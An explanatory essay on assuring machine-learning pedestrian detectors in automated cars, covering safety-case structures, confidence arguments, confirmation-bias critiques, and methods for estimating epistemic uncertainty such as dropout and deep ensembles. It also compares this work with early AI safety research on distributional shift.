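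Assumption A1 concerns the car's surroundings, including which objects it will meet and how often. A2 concerns the detector's input, for example that the camera is sharp enough to show a person 100 metres away. A3 is that the chosen type of network could meet the requirements if it had the right data and settings. If any of these is false, good evidence further down the diagram does not establish G1. For example, a detector that passed every test could become unsafe if the manufacturer later fitted a cheaper camera.

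### From stopping the car to detecting a person

The requirements in C1 have to come from the whole car, because whether a miss rate is safe depends on what the car does with the detections. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann gave the form of a typical requirement, without filling in the numbers: locate persons from a distance of X1, with a sideways accuracy of X2, a miss rate of X3 and a false alarm rate of X4.

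Bosch and York researchers supplied some of them in a 2020 paper, reprinted in Gauerhof (2024), *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*. They wanted the vehicle to stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They assumed a top speed of 60 km/h and calculated that the car needs about 50 metres to stop comfortably, so the detector has to identify people on or near the crossing from 50 metres away. It must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position, which the researchers judged a sufficient safety margin. It must also miss a person in no more than one of every five images, because the next part of the software ignores a change that lasts only one image.

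The braking calculation leaves more room than it appears to. The researchers assumed that the car loses 20 km/h every second, which would stop it in three seconds and 25 metres. The other 25 metres would give the car 1.5 seconds to react, though the researchers did not present the distance that way.

The five-image rule matters because the miss rate for single images is a poor guide to how long a person stays undetected. Suppose a detector misses people in 5 percent of images. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the same person five times in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector finds a person in all five images or in none, the chance is 5 percent.

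A real detector probably falls somewhere between these two cases. Suppose it always misses 1 percent of people, perhaps because of their clothing, and misses everyone else at random in about 4 percent of images. Its overall miss rate is still 5 percent, but it misses about one person in 100 in five consecutive images, more than 30,000 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Testing on unrelated photographs cannot distinguish these detectors, so developers need to test on sequences of images.

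SMIRK's similar five-image rule allows exceptions in only 1 percent of sequences. If errors were independent, a detector with the 7 percent miss rate that SMIRK permits would break that rule in about 4 percent of sequences, so the sequence rule is stricter than the miss-rate limit.

### Five sub-goals

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann collected causes of functional insufficiency from earlier papers, including Varshney's, and turned each into a sub-goal.

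G2 is that the developers have defined the car's surroundings well and that the training data reflect them. The most important situations are often the hardest to collect data on. For example, children rarely run in front of a test car, and it would be unethical to ask them to do so.

G3 is that the detector is robust against distributional shift, a problem the paper took from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann thought some shift was inevitable because fashions and vehicles change, and human drivers may behave differently once automated cars are common.

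G4 is uniform behaviour over critical classes of situations. Two images that look alike to a person should not produce opposite answers, as they do with adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to fool a network.

G5 concerns differences between the computers used for training and the one in the car. Image filters and buffers in the car may alter a picture slightly, and a network can learn to depend on details that exist only in the training set-up.

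G6 deals with changes to the rest of the system. For example, a carmaker may reuse a detector in a taller vehicle, where the camera looks down on pedestrians from a new angle. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann also wanted every update to handle all the situations that the previous version handled safely. This rule is demanding, because an update that reduces the number of missed pedestrians from 50 to 40 out of 1,000 still fails if the old version had found 15 of those 40.

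The argument depends on these five causes being the only important ones, but Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann did not try to show that they are. Wrong labels in the training data, for example, have no sub-goal of their own.

### What the evidence can support

The most direct evidence for G2 is an analysis of the training data. Developers can show that they have enough images overall and that the images include known difficulties, such as night, rain and partly hidden people. They can also look for combinations that nobody listed, but no analysis can show that they found them all. Good coverage also doesn't prove that the network learned the right thing from the data.

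Saliency maps give some information about what a network has learned by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced its answer. If a map highlights the white stripes of a crossing, the network may be using the stripes to predict that a person is there. The maps are good for finding such mistakes and explaining failed tests, but they are much weaker as proof of safety, because a sensible map for one image does not guarantee a sensible map for the next.

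Estimates of uncertainty can support the argument in two ways. During development, high epistemic uncertainty about a type of vehicle suggests that the training data contain too few examples of it. On the road, the path-planning software can leave more room around an object if the detector's uncertainty about it is high. Both uses depend on the estimates being reliable, which also needs evidence.

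Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann expected to rely heavily on black-box tests because inspecting the network revealed so little. They did not think developers could drive enough test hours before release, so they wanted to combine selected scenarios, simulation, statistics and observations from the road. Simulated images can show dangerous scenes easily, but using them adds the assumption that a detector's results on them carry over to real streets.

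The last kind of evidence comes from checks made while the car is driving. A person who appears in one image should normally appear in the next, so software that tracks objects can fill in an isolated miss. It can't help with the 1 percent of people in the example above whom the detector misses in every image, so the car needs another sensor, such as radar, to detect them. The car can also monitor assumption A1. If the developers expected cyclists in one image out of 50 and the detector reports none all day, either it is missing cyclists or the car is somewhere unlike the places they planned for. The car should drive more cautiously in both cases.

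Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann proposed a structure for a safety case but did not complete one. They did not train a detector, run tests or set an acceptable level of risk. They wrote that the argument would need entirely new verification techniques and proof that they work.

### Fifteen validation targets

In a 2018 paper, Gauerhof, Peter Munk and Burton developed the structure further by arranging the argument around three gaps between what people want from a detector and what it does. Underspecification means that the intended function is broader than the written specification. The semantic gap arises when the specification relies on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as what counts as a pedestrian. The deductive gap arises when developers build the component on invalid assumptions, or when the network learns the wrong features.

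One gap can cause another. If nobody mentions firefighters in the specification, the developers may not collect pictures of them, and the network may then fail to recognise a person in a helmet and heavy coat.

The paper lists 15 validation targets under the three gaps and 34 kinds of evidence for them. This is more detailed than the 2017 outline, but most of the targets contain the word "sufficiently", as in "Overfitting is sufficiently reduced", without a figure for how much is sufficient. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton did not evaluate the targets and noted that they had not justified their claim that closing these three gaps would be enough. They wanted the industry to agree on how much weight each kind of evidence deserves and when developers may stop testing.

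### Confidence in the evidence

In 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, examined the step from a test result to a claim about the road. In slightly simplified form, the step is

E(s) > T ⇒ P(G holds, given A) > C

Here *s* is a set of test images, *E*(*s*) is the result, such as the share of pedestrians detected, and *T* is the pass mark. *A* stands for the assumptions and *G* for what the detector guarantees, so the right-hand side is the claim that the detector keeps its guarantee on the road with a probability above the target *C*. The test establishes only the left-hand side, so engineers have to justify the arrow separately.

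A hypothetical example shows how it can fail. A detector must find 95 percent of partly hidden pedestrians. It finds 99 percent of those whose legs are hidden and 79 percent of those whose upper bodies are hidden. In the test set, 90 percent of the pedestrians have hidden legs, so the detector scores 97 percent and passes. On the road, only 60 percent have hidden legs, so it finds 91 percent, which is below the target.

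Burton and colleagues listed four things to show before relying on a test. The test images must be able to reveal the relevant faults, and they must represent the conditions on the road. The measured quantity must relate to safe performance, and the result must extend to untested inputs, including those with unknown causes of failure. York researchers later built arguments of this kind into a method called AMLAS.

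They tested the first of these points with a network trained on street scenes. They looked for feature maps (intermediate outputs inside the network) that responded mainly to the lower half of a person. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. Ten selected feature maps had been active for 80 to 85 percent of pedestrians, and were active for 5 to 25 percent after the lower half was covered.

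Burton and colleagues concluded that the network was sensitive to particular body parts, and that counting its errors on partly hidden people would not have revealed the cause. This resembles Koopman and Wagner's worry about a detector that depends on seeing legs. But a feature map that responds to legs should stop responding when the legs are hidden, and the reported figures do not include how many more people the network missed. If other feature maps still detected the head and shoulders, the result would be harmless. The experiment shows testers where to look for a weakness but does not establish that it is dangerous.

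Burton and colleagues judged that existing methods provided evidence "of only limited value" for a safety case. Faults found with a realistic test set are real, but the set may share the biases of the training data and omit rare cases. Another method proves that small changes to a particular image don't change the network's answer. The proof is sound for that image, but its relevance to overall performance is unclear.

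*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a method for assessing confidence in an argument as a probability. For the pedestrian detector, someone would still have to judge how likely the test images are to represent the road, with little data to base that judgement on.

### The objection from confirmation bias

People trying to show that a system is safe may look for evidence of safety and overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this criticism of safety cases for years, and examined their role in regulation in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In *NYTimes*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids the problem because the company does not choose what to show the regulator. Another participant, Andrew Rae, summarised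 her concern: regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should challenge it.

The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 supports her view. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety" and given people a false sense of security. But he was criticizing bad practice more than the idea of safety cases. As Hawkins recounts, he had also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care.

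The 2017 outline is open to the same criticism. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann took a list of reasons why detectors fail and rewrote each as a claim that the detector does not fail that way. A team with a deadline could easily collect only evidence that supports these claims. The team also chooses the test images, the measure and the pass mark, so it has many chances to favour its own detector unintentionally.

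Some engineers doubt that the bias is so serious. Peter Ladkin (2014), replying in the same discussion, asked why the people who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer from it badly. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another discussion on the list, saw no systematic difference between assessors who work with safety cases and those in civil aerospace. These people are experienced, but their impressions are weak evidence that the bias is absent, because unconscious bias is hard to notice. Hobbs (2015), however, wrote in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that research had shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce an unbiased safety case.

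A better reply is to make the search for objections part of building the argument. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, held that engineers must consider everything that could defeat the argument. Hawkins recommends challenging each claim as soon as someone writes it, before the team builds further claims on it. A challenge can be evidence that the claim is false, such as a video in which the detector misses a cyclist. It can also be a flaw in the reasoning, such as relying on test images that all came from one city. Burton and colleagues had already begun to do this in the 2019 paper, where they turned their safety claim into a search for any input that satisfies the assumptions but breaks the guarantee.

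Nobody knows how well such remedies work. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support the method, accepted that the risk of confirmation bias was credible but rejected the criticism that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They also admitted that there was little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases, though they added that the same is true of most safety activities.

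Leveson's alternative was also hard to apply to pedestrian detectors, because a regulator who rejected safety cases for them in 2019 would have had no proven process to require instead.

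## From 2015 to 2026, measuring epistemic uncertainty in neural networks

Varshney's definition of safety calls for less epistemic uncertainty, and engineers cannot tell whether they have reduced it unless they can estimate it. A classifier's confidence score is a poor estimate because it can be very high for unfamiliar inputs. Most classifiers end with a softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned that people often mistake these probabilities for the model's confidence. Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, still cautioned safety engineers that a high score need not mean a high chance of being right.

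### Dropout and deep ensembles

Training normally produces one setting of a network's parameters, although many other settings would fit the training data about equally well. Bayesian deep learning tries to account for all of them. In principle, developers would calculate how probable each setting is, given the data, and then measure how much the predictions of the probable settings differ on a new input. Large differences would mean high epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for 7.5 million parameters, so developers approximate it, often with a small sample of settings.

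Gal and Ghahramani got their sample from dropout, a technique many developers already used against overfitting. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units for each training example, and developers normally stop using it after training. Gal and Ghahramani kept it on and ran the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time. They took the average of the outputs as the prediction and the spread as the estimate of uncertainty. They proved that training with dropout amounts to approximating a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. The method also worked on existing networks trained with dropout, without retraining.

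In one test, Gal and Ghahramani trained a network to read handwritten digits and gave it 12 pictures of a "1", each rotated further than the last. It classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Over 100 passes, the score for "5" on the middle pictures ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so a single pass could have classified one as a 5 with high confidence. They thought the system should ask a person about such a picture.

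Another test used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide in Hawaii. Far beyond the data, an ordinary network predicted a senseless value with high confidence. With dropout left on, the predictions were just as bad, but their spread was wide. In networks built from ReLUs, the spread kept growing with distance from the data, but with another common type of unit it levelled off. The uncertainty estimate therefore depended partly on the type of unit, a design choice unrelated to what the network had learned about carbon dioxide.

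*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed a simpler method, in which developers train several networks, five by default, on the same data and average their predictions. Each network starts from different random parameters and gets the examples in a different order. Giving each network its own random sample of the data made the results worse, perhaps because such a sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples.

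On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, combining five networks reduced the error rate from 22.2 to 19.1 percent, and combining ten reduced it to 18.7. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, for which no answer could be right. As they added networks, the ensemble spread its probability more evenly over the ten digits. Dropout still produced very confident predictions for some letters. The drawback of ensembles is that five networks need five times the computing and memory of one.

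### Two uncertainties in street scenes

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the same network. One of their tasks was to estimate the distance to every point in a photograph. For the aleatoric part, the network outputs a prediction *f*(*x*) and also a standard deviation *σ*(*x*), which represents the noise it expects at that point. In the basic version, the loss for one point is

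L = (y − f(x))² / 2σ(x)² + ln σ(x)

The network learns to estimate its uncertainty, σ, by minimising the loss, so the training data needs no uncertainty labels. If a prediction is 4 metres out and σ is 1 metre, the loss is 8. With σ at 4 metres the loss drops to 1.9, and with σ at 20 metres it rises again to 3.0. The loss is therefore lowest when σ matches the typical size of the network's errors. In the trained network, σ was large for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges of objects.

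For the epistemic part, they used dropout with 50 passes and took the variance of the predictions. Their other task was to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They trained on different amounts of data, then tested on images of the same kind and on photographs of rooms:

| Training data | Test images | Depth: aleatoric | Depth: epistemic | Labelling: aleatoric | Labelling: epistemic |
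|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | Same kind | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| A half | Same kind | 0.521 | 4.38 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All | Same kind | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| A quarter | Rooms | 0.388 | 15.0 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All | Rooms | 0.461 | 4.87 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The columns use different units, so values can only be compared within a column. The results match what the definitions predict. On familiar kinds of image, epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training data grew, while aleatoric uncertainty showed no trend. Epistemic uncertainty was also much higher on the images of rooms.

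Kendall and Gal also concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar images. Their depth results support this, but in the labelling task aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. In the last two rows, training on four times as many street scenes did not lower the epistemic uncertainty about rooms in the labelling task. In the depth task it fell by two thirds, but the paper gives no error rates for the rooms, so the network may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

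Estimating both uncertainties slightly improved the labelling. The standard score, which measures how much the predicted regions overlap the true ones, rose from 67.1 to 67.5 percent. But their network took 150 milliseconds per image, and the 50 passes used to estimate epistemic uncertainty often made it 50 times slower. Each image would then take 7.5 seconds, and in that time a car travelling at 15 metres per second would cover more than 110 metres. Kendall and Gal left real-time estimates of epistemic uncertainty to future research.

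### The entropy formula

For classifiers, researchers usually split uncertainty with a formula based on entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Given several models, or several dropout passes, the epistemic part is

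epistemic = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the uncertainty within each model's own predictions, which counts as aleatoric. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to these methods, presents the difference between the two terms as the mutual information between the answer and the model's parameters, which is how much someone would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which model is right.

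Suppose two models estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total (bits) | Average of the two (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

The average prediction is 50 percent in both of the first two rows, so the total uncertainty is the same. In the first row, every model predicts about 50 percent, as might happen with a smudge at 80 metres. In the second, some models predict close to 0 percent and others close to 100, so at least one must be wrong. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) describes the same two ways that total uncertainty can be high.

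The formula fails in the last two rows if the object is a person lying on the road. Both models are confident and wrong, and because they agree, the epistemic part is almost zero. This could easily happen with networks that share a design and a set of training images in which nobody is lying down. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found a mild case in their experiments, where the networks agreed more about "I", which looks like a 1, than about any other letter. Disagreement is therefore good evidence that the models lack knowledge, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they have it.

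### Calibration under distributional shift

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so predictions made with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether calibration holds under distributional shift. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set, made with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. For each version, they grouped the predictions by confidence and calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

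One method, temperature scaling, rescales a trained network's raw scores so that its confidence matches its accuracy on held-out images. The table shows the gaps between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, on photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. The upper quartile is the gap that a quarter of the distorted versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
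|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Ovadia and colleagues found that every method's calibration got worse as the shift grew stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and mild distortions but poorly on strong ones, and on a set of online advertisements it was worse than no scaling. A good result on ordinary test data therefore did not guarantee one on shifted data. Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Their extra parameters did not seem to explain the advantage, because single networks with twice as many filters showed no such improvement.

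The methods would probably do worse on a road than in these tests, because every test image, however blurred, belonged to one of the known classes. When Ovadia and colleagues repeated the test of digit classifiers on letters, most methods gave confident wrong answers. They also trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. Even for the best method, fewer than 65 percent of the predictions made with at least 90 percent confidence were right.

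Calibration is also an average over many cases. If a detector makes 1,000 predictions with 95 percent confidence and gets 950 right, it is perfectly calibrated, even if all 50 errors involve people lying down.

*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) surveys earlier work and still lists ensembles among the strongest methods for both calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs. It also notes that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared methods on tables of numerical data. After the data shifted, epistemic uncertainty rose most in deep ensembles, then in dropout, and least in BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that needs fewer computing resources because its members share most of their parameters. On one of the two datasets, though, all three were about equally well calibrated after the shift,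 so a larger rise makes a shift easier to detect but does not show that the size of the estimate is right.

Two newer approaches avoid running many networks. Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output its epistemic uncertainty directly. However, *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a 2022 result showing that networks with different epistemic estimates can have the same training loss, so training does not determine which estimate is right. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95 percent. The basic guarantee holds only if new cases are exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning their order carries no information. Distributional shift breaks this condition, although a 2021 version keeps a guarantee when the data change over time.

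### Whether the two uncertainties can be separated

Kendall and Gal had noticed that a network estimating only one kind of uncertainty ranked pixels in much the same order as a network estimating only the other. Each estimate seemed to make up for the missing one. *HybridFlow* (2025) also found the two estimates tightly coupled under standard training, but less so under a new method.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) went further and used separate parameters to train the epistemic estimate on the model's reducible errors and the aleatoric estimate on lasting ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. The aleatoric estimate followed ambiguity in the labels, such as disagreement among human annotators, while the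 epistemic estimate responded more to errors and scarce data.

This is useful evidence that the estimates can behave differently. Low correlation alone would be weak evidence, because two random numbers are uncorrelated too, and because both uncertainties really are high for some inputs, such as a person lying on the road at dusk, half hidden by a van. The method also needs data that show which labels are ambiguous, but few driving datasets are likely to have several annotators for every pedestrian.

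Others doubt that there is a single correct way to divide total uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls the entropy formula a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. The same variation can count as aleatoric for one model and epistemic for another that has more features.

Young (2026) made the most direct attack in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proving that the field's usual measure conflicts with a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data would remove. In an example close to Young's, a carmaker collects all its images in Germany and then sends a car to a country where an unfamiliar sign means either "stop" or "go". Both meanings seem equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The measure counts the whole bit as epistemic because anyone who knew the local rule would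 have no uncertainty. Checking the local rule would remove the uncertainty, but a billion more German images would not reduce it.

Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only different data can reduce. The distinction is useful to engineers, who cannot tell from a single high number whether to drive the same route for another month or collect data somewhere else. It also fits Kendall and Gal's experiment, where more street scenes did not help with labelling rooms.

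Young then examined ensembles. In a version of the problem with some noise, the true epistemic part was 0.53 bits. Eight small networks gave an estimate of 0.33 bits early in training and 0.0005 bits at the end. By then, all of them had learned to output about 50 percent, the best possible answer, so the total uncertainty was correct, but the formula assigned nearly all of it to noise. The first row of the entropy table is therefore ambiguous, because two models could both give 50 percent when the input is a smudge or when both lack the same fact.

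That proof covers networks trained on many versions of a problem until they all reach the same best answer. An ensemble trained once on a single dataset is closer to the case where many parameter settings fit the data perfectly. For linear models, Young showed that the disagreement between ensemble members then depends on how widely the developers spread the random starting parameters. Doubling the spread quadruples the estimated variance on the same data.

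In this linear case, an ensemble would still rank inputs correctly, because its estimated variance grows in proportion to the true variance as an input moves outside what the training examples cover. This may help explain why ensembles do well in comparisons even though the size of their estimates is partly arbitrary. A ranking is enough to choose which images a person should look at next, but not to support a claim in a safety case that epistemic uncertainty is below some fixed limit.

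Young accepts that most practitioners, if asked, would give a weaker definition, in which some data could in principle reduce the uncertainty. Varshney's definition is of this kind, since it refers to knowledge that people could obtain in principle, and the proof does not affect it. The difficulty is with the tools engineers would use to apply the definition.

### Estimating, reducing and acting

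An estimate of epistemic uncertainty makes the car safer only if developers or the car's software act on it. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by giving the network more information, for example by adding images of people lying down to its training data and training it again. Until then, the software can make the car safer by responding to the estimate, for example by slowing down.

In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues divided driving software into three stages: perception detects what is around the car, prediction works out what other road users will do, and decision chooses how to drive. They wanted every stage to accept probabilities from the stage before it and pass its own on to the next.

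In their example, a car approaches a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The perception stage detects the other car but not that it is in the turning lane with its indicator on. If perception passes on only its most likely answer, the prediction stage predicts that the other car will go straight, and the two collide. If perception instead passes on a 30 percent chance that the car is in the turning lane, and 80 percent of cars in that lane turn across, the decision stage receives a 24 percent chance of a blocked path and can slow down in time.

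The benefit depends on how accurate perception's initial estimate is. If perception is confidently wrong and passes on a probability of 1 percent, the calculated chance of a blocked path is 0.8 percent, and the car will probably drive on. Passing uncertainty along keeps later stages from discarding it but cannot correct a bad estimate.

McAllister and colleagues acknowledged that, as far as they knew, nobody had studied how a prediction stage should use uncertain inputs, and that passing on many samples was hard to do in real time. They also preferred Bayesian methods to ensembles, because the uncertainties from an ensemble may not combine meaningfully along the chain. Ovadia and colleagues later got results that favoured ensembles, but they tested classifiers on their own, so their results do not address this objection.

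Even a perfect uncertainty estimate does not determine what the car should do. McAllister and colleagues pointed out that a car designed only to avoid collisions would never move. SMIRK does not brake when it rejects an image as unfamiliar, but another car could slow down for the same image. To choose between these responses, engineers have to compare the harm from missing a person with the harm from braking needlessly, and the estimate does not measure either harm.

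Kendall and Gal thought that real-time Bayesian tools could have averted the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016. This is doubtful, because Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing trucks, and a high uncertainty value from the camera would have saved the driver only if other software had acted on it.

The 2016 definition of safety requires reducing the risk and uncertainty of harmful events, so estimating uncertainty is not enough. Reducing the network's uncertainty with new data meets the definition, at least for the inputs those data cover. Acting safely can also meet it, because the definition concerns uncertainty about harm, not about what an image contains. Slowing a car to walking pace near an unfamiliar object does not identify the object, but it means that far fewer of the possible outcomes are severe. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* accepts such reductions from parts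 of the system outside the learning algorithm.

Engineers still need uncertainty estimates to decide what data to collect and to trigger a cautious response, as with the reject option. Some protections work without them. For example, a monitor with its own radar can stop the car even when five networks all make the same mistake and classify the road as empty.

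## From 2016 to 2018, comparison with AI safety researchers' agendas

Networks that give confident answers about unfamiliar inputs also worried AI safety researchers. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed robustness to distributional shift as one of five research problems. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and wanted to prevent accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If it had been trained in a factory, it might use cleaning products that ruin an office, or try to wash a pet with soap.

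Many of their examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward. The reward is a score its designers calculate from the results. Unlike a pedestrian detector, which only outputs boxes, an agent takes actions that change what it encounters next.

### Reweighting the training data

Developers usually have many labelled examples from the distribution a model is trained on, but few or none from the distribution it encounters in use. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that often performs well on the second distribution and can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request human input. Some of them had trained speech recognition systems on clean recordings and seen them do very badly on noisy speech while still assigning high confidence to their outputs.

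If developers know how the inputs have shifted, they can use importance weighting, which counts each training example p*(x)/p₀(x) times. In the earlier example, dusk made up 5 percent of the training images and 20 percent of driving, so each dusk image counted 20/5 = 4 times.

Reweighting works poorly when the two distributions are far apart. Suppose only 10 of 10,000 training images show dusk, and each must count 200 times, so those 10 carry a fifth of the total weight. If the detector gets one more of them wrong, its estimated error rate rises by 2 percentage points. By a common rule of thumb, the weighted set is only about as informative as 250 unweighted images. Reweighting cannot account for dusk if no training image shows it.

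Importance weighting also relies on the covariate shift assumption. Some inputs may become more or less common, but the right answer for any given input has to stay the same:

p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x)

Suppose a model predicts whether a person standing at the kerb is about to cross. In the city where the developers collected their data, 80 percent of people standing like this crossed. In another city, most of them are waiting for a bus and only 10 percent cross. The developers assume that people who look the same are equally likely to cross in both cities. Pictures from the two cities could look identical, so the developers can't test this assumption without data on who crossed in the second city, which they don't have. Amodei and colleagues thought an untestable assumption was especially bad for safety because the model could fail silently.

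Other assumptions are easier to test. Developers might assume that pedestrians are more common in the new city but look the same as before. Suppose umbrellas appear in 4 percent of the training images with pedestrians and 1 percent of those without. Any mixture of the two kinds must then have umbrellas in between 1 and 4 percent of images. If the developers find umbrellas in 10 percent of the unlabelled images from the new city, the assumption is false. A result of 3 percent would be consistent with the assumption but would not prove it. However, this approach requires a model of what the images look like, and Amodei and colleagues noted that such methods can perform very poorly when that model is wrong.

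### Assuming less about the data

All these methods work best if the chosen type of model can represent the real relationship between inputs and answers, but that relationship is often too complicated for the model. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested borrowing partially specified models from econometrics, which make assumptions about only some aspects of the data.

Their example is a form of linear regression. In one dimension it is

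y = wx + v, where the average of v is zero at every value of x

Let *x* be a car's speed and *y* the distance it travels before the driver starts to brake. Then *w* is the average reaction time and *v* is the variation between drivers, about which the developers assume nothing else. Multiplying the equation by *x* and averaging gives

E[xy] = w E[x²] + E[xv]

The last term is zero, so w = E[xy]/E[x²]. This value doesn't depend on which speeds are common in the data. If developers measure an average reaction time of 1.2 seconds in town, they can predict, without any motorway data, that a car at 30 metres per second will travel 36 metres before braking starts. The prediction fails if drivers react faster or slower on motorways, because *v* would no longer average zero there. Amodei and colleagues were unsure whether such models could handle problems as complex as those in modern machine learning.

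Partially specified models are different from Salay and Czarnecki's similarly named partial specifications. A partial specification limits what a detector may output, for instance by ruling out pedestrians above a certain height, while the developers of a partially specified model limit what they assume about the data.

A related idea is to estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data. Suppose three detectors each decide whether a pedestrian is present, and each is equally likely to be wrong whether or not someone is there. If their errors are independent, the rates at which they agree determine how accurate each one is. For two detectors with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

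2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Suppose the first and second detectors agree on 86 percent of images, the first and third on 77 percent, and the second and third on 74 percent. The left-hand sides are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. For the first detector, (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.54/0.48 = 0.81, so its accuracy is 95 percent. The same calculation gives 90 percent for the second and 80 percent for the third. It assumes that all three do better than chance. Amodei and colleagues liked this approach because it could work even after a very large shift, by correctly estimating that the error rate is high.

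Koopman and Wagner's backup system has the same weakness as this method, since both rely on failures being independent. If all three detectors miss people in dark clothes, the detectors will agree more often and the calculation will overestimate their accuracy.

Amodei and colleagues also considered what a system should do once it has detected an unfamiliar situation. It could ask a person, but that takes time, and it can be hard to work out what to ask. It might instead collect more information, for instance by moving closer to someone whose speech is unclear. Control engineers had methods for switching to a cautious plan under uncertainty, but as far as Amodei and colleagues knew, nobody had combined these with methods for detecting unfamiliar data.

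### Questions the training data cannot settle

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described almost the same problem under the name inductive ambiguity identification. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of AI systems far more capable than those of the time. They wanted a system to recognise when its training data did little to settle a case, and then to ask a person.

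They illustrated this with an old parable in which an army trains a network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, but it has learned to measure brightness, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory. His group had prepared the microscope slides for different insect species on different days, and a classifier identified the insects with remarkable accuracy from the size of the air bubbles in the slides.

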